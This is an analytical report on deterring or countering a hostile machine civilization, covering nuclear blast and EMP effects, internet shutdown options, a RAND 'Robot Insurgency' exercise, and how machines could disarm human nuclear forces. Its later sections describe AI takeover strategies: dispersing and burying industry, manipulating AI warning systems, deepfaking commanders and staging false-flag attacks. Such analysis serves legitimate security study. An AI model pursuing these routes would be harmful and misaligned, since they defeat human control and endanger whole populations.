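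Schelling gave a formula for when a threat is too likely to go off by accident. If an accident would do Y times as much harm as a successful threat does good, the chance of an accident has to stay below 1/(1 + Y). When the harm is 99 times the benefit, the limit is 1%. If a system had a 0.1% chance of a false launch each year, the cumulative chance would pass that limit in just over ten years, but people might need the system for centuries.

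Machines would make these dangers worse. They might feed false data to the sensors so that the system did not respond to a real attack. A human group that wanted a war could also try to trigger the system. If it had to respond within seconds, people would probably need an AI to run it, and would then have to trust that AI with the whole arsenal. False launches also weaken deterrence, because machines that expected a strike even if they behaved well would have less reason to do so.

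### Why it might work

The machines may have a lot to lose and little to gain from attacking people. If they value hardware and time, they would lose both in a nuclear war. They might also get most of what they want without one, by trading with people, using their land more efficiently or mining places nobody lives. If an attack were worth only 2% of what the machines had, and the chance of retaliation were 50%, people would only need to be able to destroy a little over 4% of what the machines had to deter them. Even machines with good backups might not be able to keep their losses below that level.

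Machines might also put a high value on certainty. Nobody has ever fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, and an attack would have to disable forces that had never operated under those conditions. Jervis argued in the early 1980s that no leader had ever acted under as much uncertainty as a nuclear first strike would involve. Machines could run better simulations than people, but they would still lack data from a real war. If they saw even a 3% chance of losing everything, that risk alone would outweigh a 2% gain.

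Fear can also exceed the actual danger. Jervis recounts that in the 1930s the British overestimated the damage each ton of German bombs would do by a factor of 25, which made them more reluctant to confront Hitler. Machines that couldn't rule out a hidden human weapon might hold back for similar reasons. But people couldn't rely on this, because the machines would have good reason to investigate and might be much better at it than the British were.

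### Why it might not

The machines could gain much more than extra land from an attack, because destroying people's nuclear weapons would remove the danger those weapons pose to them. The weapons that make an attack risky would therefore also be a reason to attack, especially if the machines believed that people might strike first. Myerson's advice to promise restraint would help only if the machines trusted every future human government to keep the promise.

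A widening capability gap would also weaken the threat in two ways. Better defences would lower the chance that retaliation succeeded, and better backups would lower the damage if it did. Suppose retaliation initially had a 50% chance of destroying 50% of what the machines valued, and both figures halved every two years. The machines' expected loss would fall from 25% of what they valued to about 6% after two years and under 2% after four. An attack that gained them the equivalent of 5% would stop being an expected net loss soon after the second year.

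If the gap kept growing, people would end up like the ants in Goldstein's comparison, because fighting them would take the machines almost no effort and do them almost no harm. People usually destroy an ant-hill because they want to build a road and the ants can't do enough harm to make them go around. They don't usually do it out of hostility or because they expect to gain much from it. Goldstein's analysis leaves such cases out, so it gives no reason to expect deterrence to survive a very large gap.

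Patient machines could look safer than they are. A patient machine has little reason to risk a war this year if it expects that in ten years it could fight the same war with almost no losses. Deterrence would hold as long as people could do serious damage, and the machines might keep every promise they made in the meantime. People would be alive and at peace for those years, but the machines' good behaviour would be poor evidence of what they would do once the threat had gone.

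## What could nuclear weapons and other last resorts destroy?

Deterrence by punishment works only if people can destroy a large enough share of what the machines value. The least promising target is a machine industry that has spread over most of the Earth and left people with a small territory. How much of it would people hit if they fired every warhead they had?

### How much land the warheads could cover

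*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that nine countries had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. Military stockpiles held about 9,745 of these, and the rest were retired weapons awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 were on missiles or at bases with operational forces, including 2,100 to 2,200 on high alert. Russia had 5,420 warheads, the United States 5,042 and China 620. Using the whole stockpile against machines would therefore require cooperation among governments that built their weapons to use against each other.

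A nuclear explosion wrecks buildings mainly by blast, a wave of compressed air. Engineers measure its strength as overpressure, in pounds per square inch (psi). Atomic Archive's *Overpressure* gives 5 psi as the level that completely destroys city areas. Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War* reports that a one-megaton weapon (equal to a million tons of TNT) exploded in the air produces more than 5 psi at four miles (6.4 km).

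The blast fills a volume of air, and volume grows with the cube of the radius. Eight times the energy therefore only doubles the radius and quadruples the area.

radius in km = 6.4 × cube root of the yield in megatons

A 100-kiloton weapon has a yield of 0.1 megatons. The cube root of 0.1 is 0.464, which gives a radius of 3 km and an area of about 28 square km. Ten such weapons have the same total energy as a single one-megaton weapon but would flatten more than twice as much land.

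The average warhead has a yield of more than 100 kilotons. Norwegian People's Aid's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) puts the combined yield of the 9,745 usable warheads at more than 135,000 Hiroshima bombs. At 15 kilotons per Hiroshima bomb, the total is about 2,000 megatons, or 208 kilotons per warhead. By the formula, an average warhead would flatten about 46 of the Earth's roughly 150 million square km of land.

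| What explodes | Land flattened, in square km | Share of the Earth's land |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads only | 183,000 | 0.12% |
| All usable warheads, if each were 100 kilotons | 273,000 | 0.18% |
| All usable warheads, at the average yield | 445,000 | 0.30% |
| The same, counting only land where reinforced concrete would fail | 63,000 | 0.04% |
| The 1986 peak of 70,300 warheads, at today's average yield | 3.2 million | 2.1% |

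All the usable warheads would flatten an area about the size of Sweden. The row for reinforced concrete uses an assumed failure pressure of about 20 psi, which a one-megaton weapon produces only within about 1.5 miles. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the 1986 figure. Weapons were often larger then, so the peak arsenal could have flattened somewhat more than 2% of the land, but still only a small part.

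These estimates are probably too high, because they assume every warhead arrives, explodes and hits ground that no other warhead has hit. Using the average yield also exaggerates the area a little, since a few very large weapons raise the average yield more than the area. Adding up the American stockpile type by type instead, with the yields in SIPRI's tables, gives about 39 square km per warhead.

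Some of the yields are guesses. Kristensen and Korda list Russia's 612 Yars warheads at 250 kilotons each, while the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) lists them at 100 kilotons with a question mark. The difference changes the world total by less than 5%. Fire matters more, because it can spread well beyond the area that blast destroys. But even if fire tripled the destroyed area, the whole stockpile would ruin less than 1% of the world's land.

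### Industry is easier to hit than land

An attacker would target industry rather than land for its own sake, and modern industry depends on a fairly small number of places. A large data centre is above ground and releases nearly all the electricity it uses as heat, so satellites can find it. One warhead could destroy a campus and stop every program running there, though copies stored elsewhere could start again on other computers.

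Advanced chip plants are much rarer than data centres. Most of the best chips come from Taiwan, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. The plants are also delicate, since dust, vibration or a power cut can ruin the chips in production. But destroying the plants would weaken the machine civilization slowly, because the chips already in use would keep running for years. It would have time to rebuild before the shortage became serious.

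Cutting off electricity would take effect much faster. Large transformers, which change the voltage between power stations and long-distance lines, can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and utilities may wait two years or more for a new one. They usually stand outdoors, where even a distant explosion could damage them. Big power stations are also good targets, since a single warhead could destroy several reactors on one site.

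Solar power is harder to destroy because it is spread over so much land. A gigawatt of panels covers roughly 20 square km, so a 100-kiloton weapon would flatten about 1.4 gigawatts of them. Panels are fragile, so the blast might break them over several times that area. Even then, allowing for nights and clouds, each warhead would remove only about as much electricity as one large reactor produces.

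Nuclear weapons could devastate a concentrated machine industry but not a well-dispersed one. Suppose the machines depended on 500 essential sites and people fired two warheads at each. If each warhead independently had a 70% chance of destroying its target, the attack would destroy 91% of the sites, leaving about 45. It would take 1,000 warheads, a quarter of those now deployed. With 5,000 essential sites, the same attack would take 10,000 warheads, slightly more than the world has available.

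Dispersal wouldn't require much land. An average warhead flattens buildings up to 3.8 km away, so one warhead can't destroy two sites that are 8 km apart. Machines could place 10,000 sites 8 km apart in a square grid covering 640,000 square km, which is less than 0.5 per cent of the Earth's land. They would then have more sites than people have usable warheads. They would need extra roads, pipes and power lines, and some plants work poorly when split into smaller ones. An industry built for efficiency, as today's mostly is, would be much more vulnerable than one built to survive an attack.

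Burial offers even more protection. A one-megaton weapon exploding on the ground digs a crater roughly 300 metres across, while the same weapon exploding in the air would flatten ordinary buildings over a circle almost 13 km across. Some bombs do better against buried targets. Kristensen and Korda report that in 2025 the United States finished its first B61-13, a bomb for "certain harder and large-area military targets". But tunnels several hundred metres down in hard rock would probably survive most warheads.

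Machines could operate underground more easily than people because they don't need air, food or daylight, but they would still need to get rid of heat. A 100-megawatt computing hall gives off about 100 megawatts of heat, and the pipes or shafts that carried it to the surface would be targets. Solar farms and open-pit mines would have to stay on the surface.

### How long would rebuilding take?

If a fraction f of the industry survived and its output then doubled at a steady rate, the recovery time would be

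recovery time = doubling time × ln(1/f) / ln 2

Binder estimates that a fully automated economy would double in one year. At that rate, the machines would recover in about three and a half years if 9% survived, and in 6.6 years if 1% did. If damage to the supply chain slowed doubling to four years, recovery would take 14 years from 9% and almost 27 from 1%.

A steady doubling is the best case for the machines, because it assumes that part of every industry survives. If half of the power stations survived but no chip plants or factories for chip-making tools did, the machines would have plenty of electricity but could not make new advanced chips until they had rebuilt the longest supply chain in the economy. A chip plant takes several years to build today, even with all its suppliers in business. People would therefore gain most by destroying every copy of something that the machines would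 be slow to replace.

The machines could prepare by keeping spare tools and simpler, older kinds of chip plant in many places. People could make recovery harder by holding some warheads back and hitting important factories as the machines rebuilt them. In the 500-site example, people would still have more than 8,000 usable warheads after the attack, unless the machines had destroyed them.

### What would hurt people more than machines?

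The same nuclear explosions would affect people and machines differently, but the radiation released at the moment of explosion accounts for little of that difference. SCOPE's *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I* explains that gamma rays and neutrons travel at most several kilometres through air at sea level, and that blast or heat would probably kill anyone close enough to receive a lethal dose. Most machines that close would also be wrecked.

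Fallout reaches much further. It forms when an explosion on or near the ground sucks up soil, which comes down as radioactive dust. Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War* describes a one-megaton weapon exploding 1.8 km above Detroit. This explosion produces no significant fallout, and its blast damages a wider area than a ground explosion would. People attacking surface factories could therefore avoid most of the fallout, but to reach buried ones they would need ground explosions, which would spread it.

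Without treatment, a radiation dose of around 4 grays kills about half the people who receive it. Electronics vary a lot, but many ordinary chips keep working after 100 grays or so, and some chips made for spacecraft withstand 1,000 or more.

Suppose fallout gives off 10 grays an hour at a place one hour after the explosion. The rate falls about tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time, so it would fall to 1 gray an hour after seven hours and 0.1 after two days. A person standing there from one hour after the explosion would receive 4 grays in about half an hour. A robot that stayed there forever from the same time would receive about 50 grays in total, and if its chips could withstand 100, it could keep working.

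After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, robots broke down on the reactor's roof, and the Soviet authorities sent up soldiers instead, for a minute or two at a time. The radiation there was far more intense than in this example, but cameras and sensors can fail before the main chips do. Still, machines could probably repair a factory in most fallout zones weeks before people could safely live there.

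Nuclear winter would widen the difference. If burning cities sent enough soot into the upper atmosphere, the soot could block sunlight for years and cool the whole planet. Crops need warmth as well as light, and one frost in the growing season can destroy a rice harvest. People thousands of kilometres from the nearest explosion could starve.

The same soot would reduce solar power. If machines got 60% of their electricity from the sun and the soot halved the sunlight, they would lose 30% of their supply. They could shut down less important work and rely more on nuclear or geothermal power. Cold weather would make data centres easier to cool, although ice and storms could damage power lines.

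The severity of a nuclear winter is uncertain because it depends on how much burns and how high the smoke rises. A desert factory made of steel and concrete has much less to burn than a city full of wood, plastic and fuel, so an attack on machines far from any city might cool the climate only slightly. If the machines were among people in cities, an attack would burn those cities and could ruin the harvests that survivors needed.

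### An electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear weapon can damage electronics over a much larger area if it explodes in space. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by RAND in November, examines this option. Vermeer told Vox that people propose "wild options" for stopping an AI as if they were viable. He chose three options that the United States could perhaps carry out alone, quickly and worldwide. He left out attacks on power stations and computing sites because he doubted they could have global reach, which fits the area calculation above.

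Vermeer considers an AI that has escaped human control, is spreading through the world's computers and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. He assumes it can function without humans to maintain it. This scenario is closer to machines mixed into the human economy than to a machine state with its own territory.

A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse has three parts. The first and fastest, E1, does most of the damage to electronics. E2 resembles lightning, and the slower E3 can wreck power lines and transformers. Vermeer concentrates on E1, which can reach 50,000 volts per metre on the ground. At that strength, a wire one centimetre long would pick up 500 volts, which could permanently damage small components. Devices attached to long cables would be in more danger. Above a certain yield, a bigger bomb produces only a slightly stronger pulse.

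A nuclear weapon generally has to explode less than 100 km up to produce the strongest electromagnetic pulse at ground level. The pulse could then cover more than a million square km, but most of that area would receive less than half of the peak strength. Only about 100,000 square km would receive more than three-quarters of the peak, though that is still about 2,000 times the area that an average warhead could flatten.

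Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at this strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land, or 15 million square km, would take about 150. At that rate, covering all the land would take 1,500, or about 15% of the usable warheads. The explosions would also have to be spaced out, because each one ionises the atmosphere and weakens later pulses until the air recovers. Nobody knows how long that takes, and the machines could use the time to protect equipment that was still working.

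Buildings would also weaken the pulse. Windowless metal siding provides 20 decibels of shielding, which cuts the field to a tenth, so the one-centimetre wire would pick up 50 volts instead of 500. Brick and concrete provide less shielding, but still a significant amount. Many devices also have some protection against static electricity, which helps. Vermeer thinks large computing centres, the most obvious targets, may be especially well shielded. The pulse might do more harm by damaging the grid that supplies them.

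He concludes that a pulse attack would make sense only if four things were true:

1. The pulse would do enough damage to the equipment that the AI depends on. Vermeer sees no practical way to find this out without setting one off.
2. The United States would have enough suitable warheads, and missiles that could deliver them to the right places.
3. The attack would harm the AI more than it harmed people's ability to survive and keep fighting. If the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, people might cripple their own power and communications for nothing.
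4. Other nuclear powers would not respond with their own weapons. Without warning and agreement, the attack would look to them exactly like a nuclear first strike.

Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four conditions would hold, especially for a worldwide attack. If people knew where the AI was running, they could instead cut the power to those data centres or that region, which would do less damage.

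Against a machine state with its own territory, people could aim the pulses away from their own cities, so the third condition would be easier to meet. But the machines would have designed their own buildings, and they could put metal around every computer and keep spare transformers under cover. I think a pulse would work best as a surprise against machines that still relied on equipment designed for people, and worst against a civilization that had years to prepare.

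### Cutting off the internet

An AI that copies itself from computer to computer needs a network, so people might try to shut down the internet. Vermeer considers three ways to do this.

One way to disable the internet is to attack the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell each other where to send data. If the largest network companies all withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of these companies are outside the United States, and automatic systems might reverse the changes. A government could also seize or revoke the few central keys used by a security upgrade to the protocol, but few networks use the upgrade. In a 2022 survey, only 15% of respondents had reviewed or tested it.

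Another option is to attack the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers. Nine have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer thinks this might be the more practical option. Stored copies of the addresses would keep the system working for a while, but most lookups would probably fail after about a day. The attack might disrupt people more than an AI, which could use the numerical addresses directly.

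The most thorough method is to disconnect the equipment. Submarine cables carry more than 99% of internet traffic between continents, and more than 600 are active or planned. Networks also connect at more than 1,000 exchange points. But traffic is concentrated. By one estimate, 50 to 70% of the world's internet traffic passed through data centres in a single Virginia county in 2016. Disabling the top 10 to 20 exchange points and some groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. The AI could still use satellites, connections within countries and the private networks of large companies.

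All three methods would seriously harm people, who use the internet to run banks, power systems and emergency services. They would only contain the AI, and people would then have to find and remove every copy without the internet to help them coordinate. A shutdown would achieve even less against a self-sufficient machine civilization, which could build its own cables and satellites.

### Sending AI after AI

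Vermeer's last option is to release specialised AI programs against the rogue one. He describes two kinds, neither of which exists yet. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. "Hunter/killer" programs would look for the rogue AI on each computer and delete it.

The vermin and the hunter/killer program would both have to break into computers that the rogue AI might be defending. The vermin would also need to change themselves as it learned to fight them. People could build in an off switch, but the rogue AI might find and use it. A hunter/killer program restricted enough to stay under control may lose to an opponent with no restrictions, while one without those restrictions may become a second rogue AI.

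People could run the programs hunting a rogue AI on whole data centres, which would be an important advantage if the AI had to steal computing power from thousands of separate machines. If it could steal only a tenth as much as the hunting programs had, they might win even under tighter restrictions. A machine civilization with its own data centres would not need to steal computing power.

Vermeer suggests attacking with AI programs first, then shutting down the internet to limit the spread of whatever survives, and using a nuclear pulse as the last resort. The order matters because shutting down the internet would also stop the AI programs from spreading, and a pulse could destroy the computers they ran on.

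He concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to stop an AI that has already spread around the world, and that countries need to plan and coordinate before a crisis because acting alone at short notice is risky and probably not enough. Since there may be no effective way to stop such an AI, he considers it extremely important to prevent the situation from arising. He describes the analysis as preliminary. He relies on published engineering studies for the pulse but speculates about the AI programs, and he did not examine local shutdowns or attempts to deter the AI.

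### What officials did in an exercise

All of these options assume that people know who is attacking them. RAND researchers explored what might happen if people didn't know, in an exercise called "Robot Insurgency". Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues reported the results in *Infinite Potential* (October 2025). Vermeer was one of the researchers, so the exercise isn't fully independent of his own paper.

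They ran the same scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with small changes between runs. Each session lasted two hours and had 11 to 14 participants, who played senior officials advising the US president. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of officials.

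The exercise began with a huge cyberattack on robots, drones, self-driving vehicles, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were happening around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. After the participants discussed what to do, the scenario jumped forward a week. They learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and spread worldwide, and were taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

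The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to move forces quickly to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that might include China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly prepare to fight China while working closely with it, so blaming the wrong attacker in the first week could have ruled out the right response a week later.

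Some measures made sense whoever was to blame. Participants suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have taken over, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to China set up in advance.

Once they knew that AI agents were responsible, participants in all four runs wanted to counterattack but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many thought that an effective response might be almost impossible because the agents had already spread so far. Participants in two runs also discussed the public's role. Some wanted civilians to help, perhaps by destroying potentially dangerous machines, while others feared that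 civilians would destroy equipment the country needed.

The exercise is weak evidence of whether any of these measures would work, because the researchers decided in advance how far the AI had spread and the participants had only two hours. It is better evidence of how officials and analysts would think under pressure, though four groups of mostly American national security specialists can't represent every government. It also suggests that a hostile AI could benefit from making its first attack look Chinese, because the United States might then spend the crucial first days preparing for war with one of the countries whose help it would need most.

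## Could machines disarm the human side?

A nuclear arsenal can threaten machines only if enough of it would survive their attack, receive an order to fire and reach its targets. To meet these conditions, governments hide some weapons on submarines and trucks and harden others, mostly by putting them in underground silos. They build missiles that can get past defences, an ability strategists call penetration, and maintain command systems that should still deliver orders after an attack.

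These protections work against the sensors, missiles and interceptors that an opponent has at the time. Governments replace nuclear forces slowly, and a new missile submarine usually serves for several decades. If machines improved their sensors every year, a submarine still on patrol could stop being a deterrent without its owners knowing.

Hiding some weapons and hardening others provides a backup if either method fails, because an opponent that can find every submarine still has to destroy the silos. But every weapon depends on command, and nearly every weapon also has to get past defences.

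### Hiding

Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find, for reasons that Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours. A searcher has to cover tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so the searcher mostly has to listen, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Machines would have to find every armed submarine, track them all at once and sink them almost simultaneously. Missing one could be disastrous, since Winter-Levy says a submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

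AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects AI to make equipment so cheap that a leading country could watch the oceans with radar and laser satellites and use underwater drones to follow any submarines it found. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, is more doubtful because small drones have little power and can't easily communicate underwater. Even watching the narrow passages that British and Chinese submarines use would take a huge number of sensors, and people could send out decoys that sound like submarines. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, though he presumably wasn't considering an opponent like a machine civilization.

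Submarines have been vulnerable before. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that technology is making it harder for states to hide and protect their arsenals. Their Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, points out that for periods of the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy doesn't think the United States could ever have destroyed the whole Soviet arsenal, but a fairly small lag in technology was enough to expose a superpower's submarines.

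Russia and China also hide missiles on trucks. Horowitz notes that knowing where a truck is at one moment isn't enough to destroy it, because it can move before a weapon arrives. A truck driving at 40 km an hour could be anywhere within 20 km after half an hour, an area of more than 1,200 square km. Machines would therefore need to watch every truck continuously or strike much faster.

Lalwani describes cheap ways to make it harder for machines to disarm the human side, such as covering roads with netting and building decoys. With nine convincing decoys for each real launcher, machines that couldn't tell them apart would have ten times as many targets. People could use these methods without matching the machines' technology, but the decoys would become useless if the machines learned to recognise them.

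### Hardening

Silos don't move and satellites can photograph them, so they are safe only if they can withstand a near miss. More accurate warheads have already removed much of this protection. Lieber and Press's brief estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. If an attacker fired two warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead succeeded or failed independently, about 166 silos would have survived in 1985 but only about two in 2017.

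Hardening is probably the first protection machines could overcome, because they would need only enough missiles about as accurate as those the United States already has. They might not need nuclear weapons for every target, since conventional weapons are now accurate enough in some cases, according to Lieber and Press.

People could fire the silo missiles before the attack arrived, which is called launch on warning. But a missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, so leaders would have even less time to decide, using only sensor data. Whether the missiles could be launched before they were destroyed would then depend more on the warning system than on the strength of the silos.

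### Penetration

If people retaliated, the machines would have to detect missiles travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, predict their paths and hit them, all within half an hour. Missiles can also release decoys, which usually cost much less than interceptors. Winter-Levy says the United States has discussed spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

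Pimpale argues that AI could make intercepting a missile cheaper than building one. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000, the defender would spend a tenth as much.

Such a large saving would be difficult, judging by Pimpale's own figures. The launch companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace spend roughly 50% to 70% of their money on research, development and administration. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To cut costs tenfold, AI would also have to make manufacturing and components much cheaper. Pimpale expects it to do some of this without better robots, and a self-sufficient machine civilization could go further because robots would do the physical work.

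Decoys could cancel out even a tenfold saving on interceptors. In a hypothetical example, each $1 million missile carries 20 decoys that cost $10,000 each. If the interceptors can't tell the decoys from the warhead, the machines need 21 interceptors at $100,000 each, or $2.1 million in total, to stop a package that cost people $1.2 million. If the interceptors can tell the difference, the machines need only one. To tell them apart, the machines would need good data on human decoys, which people would have strong reasons to hide or falsify.

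*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes a threat that no missile defence could stop. A weaker state could threaten to detonate a hidden nuclear stockpile in place, causing a nuclear winter. This might deter another state, but it would be a poor threat against machines because a nuclear winter would harm people far more than machines.

### Command

To keep an arsenal from being fired, machines would have to stop valid orders from reaching any surviving weapon. Lalwani says the American command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars and aircraft, while the defence analyst Iskander Rehman puts the number above 250 in the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. Some countries have command bunkers 700 metres underground that might survive even a direct hit.

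Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the biggest uncertainty. An attacker would need lasting access to some of the best-protected networks, and the owner might discover the intrusion and treat it as the start of a war. The attacker also couldn't test its software on the real system. Goldstein and Salib add that the weapons themselves are simple and not connected to a network, so hackers would have to attack the systems that transmit the orders.

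Even cutting off all orders might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may instruct the commander to retaliate. The commander opens it after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. Other governments could authorize more commanders to launch. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the United States might do this if it feared that drones could kill the president, who, as far as the public knows, is the only person who can order a launch. Authorizing more people would make retaliation harder to prevent, but it would also increase the risk of a launch by mistake.

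### How many weapons would be left?

If machines attack 200 weapons and have a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, ten weapons survive on average. The chance that none survives is 0.95 to the power of 200, or about 1 in 29,000. To have even a 50% chance of destroying all 200, the machines would need a 99.65% chance of destroying each one.

In practice, weapons share submarines, software and chains of command, so many can fail together. The table shows how much this matters.

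| How the 200 weapons could fail | Average number left to fire | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| Each weapon independently | 10 | 1 in 29,000 |
| In groups of 20, on ten submarines that each have a 95% chance of being sunk | 10 | 60% |
| Each independently, plus a 10% chance that one command failure stops them all | 9 | 10% |

The average is nearly the same in all three cases, so it is a poor guide to whether people still have a deterrent. They would learn more by looking for anything that all the weapons have in common. Missile defences would further reduce the number of missiles that arrive. If they stopped 80% of the missiles in the first case, two would arrive on average, and there would be a 13% chance that none did.

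Ten surviving warheads might be enough to deter a state. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes an optimistic school of thought that holds that even a vulnerable arsenal strongly deters attack. American policy has long given more weight to damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Machines might have much less to fear, since ten warheads could destroy only 2% of their essential sites if they had 500, and 0.1% if they had 10,000. Machines could therefore effectively disarm people without destroying every weapon.

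### Does the debate about states apply to machines?

The argument that AI could end mutual deterrence rests on more than better missile accuracy. Goldstein and Salib report a claim by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that superintelligent AI could find an opponent's nuclear weapons with advanced sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also take the danger seriously in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises their view as being that a great power close to superintelligence could gain a window in which to disarm its rivals.

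Goldstein and Salib accept that machines could disarm the human side but think it's far from obvious. They warn against assuming that a sufficiently advanced AI can do anything. Rehman expects AI to speed up the contest between hiding and finding without ending it, because AI can also produce better decoys and false signals. Edward Geist of RAND calls this use of AI a "fog of war machine".

Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends mainly on whether AI progress gives one side new military advantages faster than the other can adapt. Among today's states, he expects defenders will usually have time for countermeasures. A machine civilization is by definition the faster innovator, so his conclusion is weakest in the case this report considers.

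The arguments from physics apply about as well to machines as to states, since machines can't make seawater transparent to radar. But machines might invent methods of detection that no one has thought of, and countermeasures help only if people know they need them. People could see machines launching thousands of satellites, but might never notice a program that extracted more information from existing sensors. To deceive the machines, people would also have to use either AI weaker than their opponent's or stronger AI that they might not be able to trust.

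Political restraint may not apply to machines. The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons, partly because its leaders doubted that the public would accept an attack. Lalwani also asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the location of every Chinese weapon. Machines would have no voters and might trust their own analysis, although, like humans, they couldn't rehearse the attack.

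People would be harder to disarm than a single state because nine countries have nuclear weapons. If machines had a 90% chance of disarming each country, independently of the others, their chance of disarming all nine would be 39%. The chances wouldn't be fully independent, because a breakthrough in finding submarines would threaten several countries at once. But the nine use different weapons and command systems, so no single software flaw is likely to disable them all.

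### Disarming people without a battle

Machines might not need to destroy anything if people relied on AI to run their warning and command systems. Armed forces have good reasons to want AI there, since it could recognise a missile launch faster than people can and give leaders more time to think. But Horowitz points out that developers would have to train it on simulated attacks, because there have been almost no real ones, and that an opponent might feed it false signals.

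People also tend to trust a computer's output over their own judgement, which is called automation bias. Petrov disbelieved his computer in 1983, but an officer whose AI system had been right every day for ten years might believe it. The system could influence a decision without making it. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that an algorithm may give commanders under pressure a menu of options that leaves out more creative solutions.

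A machine civilization that could manipulate the warning system might hide a real attack until it was too late to launch the silo missiles. It might also make an attack appear to come from another country, so that people fired their weapons at each other.

Horowitz argues that states are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI when they are confident that their second strike would survive. A growing capability gap would reduce that confidence. Governments might then hand more of their nuclear systems to AI in order to react faster, just as machines were getting better at subverting those systems. Governments would also have to ask whether their own AI was loyal, especially if it was closely related to the machines they feared.

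Machines could also target the people in the system. Rehman describes deepfakes that perfectly imitate individuals in the nuclear chain of command. Codes agreed in advance offer some protection, because a fake order would also need the right code. But once officers knew that fakes were circulating, they might doubt genuine orders too. If an order had to pass through five people, and each had a 10% chance of rejecting it as a fake, it would get through only 59% of the time. Requiring more people to check an order makes an unauthorised launch less likely, but it also gives machines more people to confuse.

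Machines might not need to lie to talk humans out of retaliating. If a president agreed not to retaliate in return for the machines sparing the survivors of an attack, the machines would have removed the threat without disabling any warheads.

### What governments have promised

China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States have said they will not give AI a role in key decisions about nuclear weapons, according to Horowitz. In 2022, the United States promised to keep a "human in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

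A much larger group of countries supported the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (December 2025), a resolution that demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including any that use AI. It passed by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions. But Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, note that every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, so China, India and Pakistan abstained.

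President Donald Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding on human control of military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that people should always be involved in AI's military decisions, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement was not in any written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance.

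Russia and North Korea have left more room for automation. Rehman writes that Russia has reportedly kept Perimeter, its partly automatic retaliation system. North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system.

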